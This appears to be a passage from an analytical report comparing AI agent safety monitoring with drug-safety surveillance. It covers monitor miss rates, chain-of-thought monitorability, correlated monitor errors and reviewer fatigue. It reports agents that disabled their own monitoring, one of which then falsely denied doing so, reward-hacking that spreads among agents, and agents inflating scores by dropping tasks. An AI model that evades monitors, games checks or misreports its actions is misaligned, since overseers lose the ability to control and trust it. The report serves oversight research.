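|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions | 52 | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 94% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous instructions | 142 | 19% | 20% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, simpler tasks | 193 | 86–89% | No firm figure |
| *ImpossibleBench*, complex tasks | 2,371 | 42–65% | No firm figure |
| *AutoMonitor-Bench*, 22 monitors | 1,505 | About 30% to over 90% | Varied widely |
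| Kezendirane, stronger monitor | 14 | 64% | 2% |

The first figure for auto mode is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 91%. Anthropic found those actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed, just as drug-safety reference sets leave out unnoticed harms.

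The independent test used cases chosen for their difficulty, and an AI judge, with some human review, decided which actions counted as harmful. Of the 253 actions in that test, 93 never reached the checking model, because auto mode permits some kinds of action automatically. Recall was still only about 30% among the actions the model did check. Both results may be accurate for their own tasks, so a customer would need to know which tasks are closer to its own work.

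Monitors often detect a harmful action but judge it acceptable. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Zhong and colleagues' monitors let through some cheats that came with a plausible technical justification.

Kezendirane's stronger monitor also missed a kind of manipulation that its instructions didn't mention. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but flagged none of 30 examples, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. In a repeat of the test, a smaller model flagged all 25 examples, but its explanations described things that had not happened, so it probably hadn't understood the manipulation either. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 known exploits with one false alarm. A language model is therefore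 most useful for harms that no rule covers, which is the kind the stronger monitor missed.

Training a monitor on known kinds of misbehaviour may not help it detect other kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on similar examples fell from 59% to zero. But when the misbehaviour was exploiting loopholes in coding tasks, the trained model missed 86% of cases. A drug-safety detector that learns which events usually appear on labels has the same weakness.

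Results are better in clear-cut cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) found language models highly effective at spotting cheating on programming problems. Its researchers read every solution that any of their detectors had flagged, so they could count the false alerts. They assumed that the unflagged solutions contained no cheating, so their figure for the amount of cheating is only a minimum.

### Whether written reasoning can be monitored

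An AI agent's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", could reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it, if the reasoning reflects what determines the agent's behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses three kinds of test for this, each with a separate monitor that reads the reasoning but not the final answer.

An intervention test adds something to a question, such as a hint, and checks whether the monitor can detect its influence. In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps needed for a solution, such as the theorems the model used. In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the final answer.

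Scores depend heavily on the task. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models that pass each input through the same layers several times. Under ordinary conditions, both scored above 99% on three tasks, one of them about legal judgments, but 29% to 38% on a task about safety. The averages, between 71% and 75%, would be a poor guide to the scores on any of these tasks.

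*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. Some researchers hope that monitoring will work in such cases, since the reasoning should contain whatever led to the answer. But on some questions, two small models gave the answer suggested by a hint only when they reasoned in writing, and the monitor still did not always detect the hint's influence.

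Training can also make reasoning less informative. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear decline in how well monitors could read that reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough training of this kind would weaken monitoring. Drug safety offers no lessons on this problem because medicines don't produce an account of what they are doing.

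### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall flags nine of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, reviewers receive about 1,000 false alerts as well, and fewer than 1% of all flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them takes about 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people.

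The real rates for auto mode are worse than these invented ones. Its false-alert rate of 0.4% would produce about 4,000 false alerts a day, which would take more than 330 hours to read. Anthropic avoids most of this work by sending the block back to the agent instead of to a person, so a false alert usually leads to just one more attempt at the task. Drug regulators can't do the same, because even a temporary block on a medicine could harm the patients who need it. But automatic blocking works only for a monitor that checks actions before they happen, and nobody will look for patterns across the blocked actions unless the company assigns someone to do so.

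A second monitor could catch some of the harmful actions that the first one misses. If each monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss 1% of them (10% of 10%). But if the second monitor misses 80% of what the first one missed, both miss 8%.

| | One monitor | Two, independent errors | Two, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed per day | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
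| Share missed | 10% | 1% | 8% |

If the second monitor also raises 1,000 false alerts a day, mostly on different actions, it adds about 83 hours of reading a day. The company then catches roughly one more harmful action a day if the two monitors' misses are independent. If the monitors tend to miss the same actions, it catches one more every five days, which takes more than 400 hours of extra reading. There would be less extra reading if the false alerts overlapped as well.

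A company can instead use a second check to remove false alerts, acting only when both checks agree. Auto mode's two stages work this way. The quick first stage flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. Together, the two stages block only 0.4% of ordinary actions but miss 17% of harmful ones.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors overlap a good deal. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, and models will sometimes agree by chance when there are few wrong answers to choose from.

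*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The two monitors' misses in the invented example with overlapping errors have a correlation of about 0.78, so the example is plausible. But forecasting differs from monitoring, and the human figures come from other research, whose questions may have been easier or harder.

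Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that related models tend to share errors, and that accurate models do too. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI monitors. Weak monitors made different mistakes, but the mistakes became more alike as the monitors improved. Choosing a group of monitors for their diversity did not beat the best single monitor. The paper cites other research in which groups did better than their individual members, but argues that this advantage is unlikely to last as monitors improve. These findings don't measure how much a second monitor would help a particular company, which would have to test the pair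 on its own agents.

One might expect people's mistakes to overlap less with a machine's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that can test this. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
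|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

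The testers were not working on their own projects, so careful users might do better, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests. That rate alone does not prove inattention, because most of the requests are probably safe. The change in the testers' behavior is stronger evidence, as they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

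### Where the comparison with drugs holds

| Feature | Medicines | AI agents | Status of the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harms | Most alerts are false | Most alerts are false | Carries over (inferred from arithmetic) |
| Reference sets | Mostly known reactions | Mostly misbehaviour that someone noticed or staged | Carries over (measured) |
| Reviewers | Attention may fall as alerts accumulate | The same | Carries over (measured) |
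| Exposure | Nobody counts every user | Logs can count every action | AI has the advantage (inferred) |
| Repeat tests | Rarely safe or possible | Engineers can rerun a case | AI has the advantage (measured) |
| Response to monitoring | None | Agents have weakened monitors | New problem (measured, cause unknown) |
| Influence on one another | One patient's reaction does not cause another's | Agents copy one another | New problem (measured in experiments) |

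Kezendirane's study shows how useful repeat tests can be. In one scripted example, an agent had to check six orders against delivery records. It checked three properly and removed the other three from its list, which gave it a score of 100%. Kezendirane replayed the log in a fresh copy of the system with the three orders put back, and the score fell to 50%, showing that the removal had inflated it. In another example, an agent attempted all six orders and made mistakes on three. It also scored 100%, but this was an honest failure because there was no manipulation to undo.

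Developers can also build test cases whose correct answers they know, as Zhong and colleagues did with their contradictory tests. Drug-safety researchers cannot do this with real reactions. But an AI monitor that does well on staged misbehaviour may still do badly on real misbehaviour, which is usually less clear-cut. Half of the examples in *AutoMonitor-Bench* were harmful, so precision on that test would be far higher than in live use, where harm is rarer.

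Automated reviewers also struggle with long logs. Kezendirane cites research in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions at least twice as often when those actions came after a very long stretch of harmless activity. People miss rare targets in a similar way, though the cause may be quite different.

### Agents that respond to monitoring

Unlike drugs, AI agents can directly affect the system that monitors them. In pharmacovigilance, the people around a drug may react, as when doctors report more after publicity, but the drug itself does not. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened their safety monitoring during routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both had treated ordinary instructions as permission, and one then falsely denied what it had done. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says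 its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI said that the agents might simply have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Measurements therefore show that agents sometimes weaken monitoring, but it is conjecture that any of them did so to avoid being monitored. The remedy depends on the reason, because clearer instructions might be enough for an agent that misunderstood its task but could not be relied on for one that was trying to avoid detection.

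Either way, the company receives no alerts and may take this as good news. The total number of flags might not reveal the problem. In the earlier example, the monitor raises about 1,009 flags a day, and that number would vary by 30 or so by chance. If 1% of the agents ran without monitoring, the company would receive about 10 fewer flags, a drop too small to notice. Comparing the number of actions taken with the number checked would reveal the gap at once, because 10,000 actions would be missing from the second count. This remedy is inferred from arithmetic, and it works only if the agents cannot alter either count.

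### Agents that influence one another

Misbehaviour can spread among AI agents, whereas one patient's side effect does not normally make the next patient's more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

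Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. The effect also varied by model and task. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and on one problem in the large networks, no agent did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Whether it spreads this easily among agents in ordinary use is uncertain.

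If it does, an average rate of harm will be misleading. Ten harmful actions a day on average could mean 10 every day, or none for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. On that day, a monitor with 90% recall would raise 900 correct flags alongside 1,000 false ones. Even if reviewers could not read every flag, they would soon notice that nearly half were correct. But if the agents were all copying a trick that the monitor doesn't recognise, it might miss all 1,000. A monitor's average recall is therefore a poor guide to its recall on a day when every harmful action is of the same kind.

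Copying also makes each miss more harmful, so under Norén and colleagues' rule reviewers should look at less suspicious actions too. Suppose a missed cheat that nobody copies does as much damage as 50 wasted reviews. Reviewers should then check any action with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being harmful. If every missed cheat led to four copies, each as harmful as the original, the damage would equal 250 wasted reviews, and the threshold would fall to 1 in 251. The number of copies is invented, but any harmful copying lowers the threshold, so a company should accept more false alerts where agents can see one another's work.

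### Companies that monitor their own products

Drug companies process most of the case reports about their own medicines, and AI developers have even more control over how their products are monitored. Anthropic and OpenAI each build the agents, run the monitors, keep the logs and decide what to publish. Both kinds of company know their own products best, but they may lose money if they find harm.

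In a 2015 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic analysed reports that drug companies had to send to the FDA within 15 days because the reactions were serious and unexpected. About 10% were late, and reports involving a patient's death were more likely to be late than the others. The legal deadline therefore did not ensure prompt reports of the most serious cases. The delays do not prove that companies were hiding deaths, since a death can take longer to investigate.

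Reports that a company never sends are harder to count, because outsiders do not know they exist. In 2012 British inspectors discovered about 80,000 reports that the drug company Roche had collected through an American patient support programme. Roche had not assessed whether it should send them to European regulators as suspected reactions. The reports included 15,161 deaths, many of which may have been due to the patients' illnesses. The European Medicines Agency concluded in 2013 that the failure had not changed the balance of benefits and risks for any of the medicines.

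No analysis of EudraVigilance could have found those reports, because they were not in it. The inspectors found them by examining the company's own records, so this case shows that an inspection can uncover reports that automated screening cannot. A single case is not enough to establish whether inspections also make companies report more reliably afterwards, since a company might improve its procedures permanently or only while inspectors are paying attention.

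The same reasoning suggests that outsiders should inspect AI developers' monitoring. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering miss rate of 17% for auto mode, but it chose the test, and the independent researchers found a much higher rate on their own tasks. Developers also have an uneven incentive when they set the threshold, because customers complain about false alerts straight away but may never learn about a miss. This may push developers towards monitors that flag too little. That is conjecture, but an inspector could check it by rerunning a saved log at several thresholds.

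An inspection of this kind would need a large sample. In the example with a million actions a day, a sample of 300 flags would include only about three correct ones, too few to show whether the company wrongly dismisses half of all correct flags. A sample of 3,000 flags would include about 27 correct ones and would take 250 hours to read at five minutes each. Harmful actions that the monitor never flagged would be much harder to find, since only about one in every million unflagged actions is harmful. Inspectors would do better to plant known examples of harmful actions and see whether the monitor catches them.

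AI could also help to inspect human organisations. A language model could search a drug company's call notes, emails and complaint files for descriptions of side effects, then compare them with the reports the company has sent to regulators. In principle, this could have found Roche's unassessed reports years earlier, but the benefit is conjectural. Staff who knew that software was reading their notes might write less down. The software could search only the files the company gave it, whereas Roche's inspectors could question staff and ask for records that nobody had mentioned.
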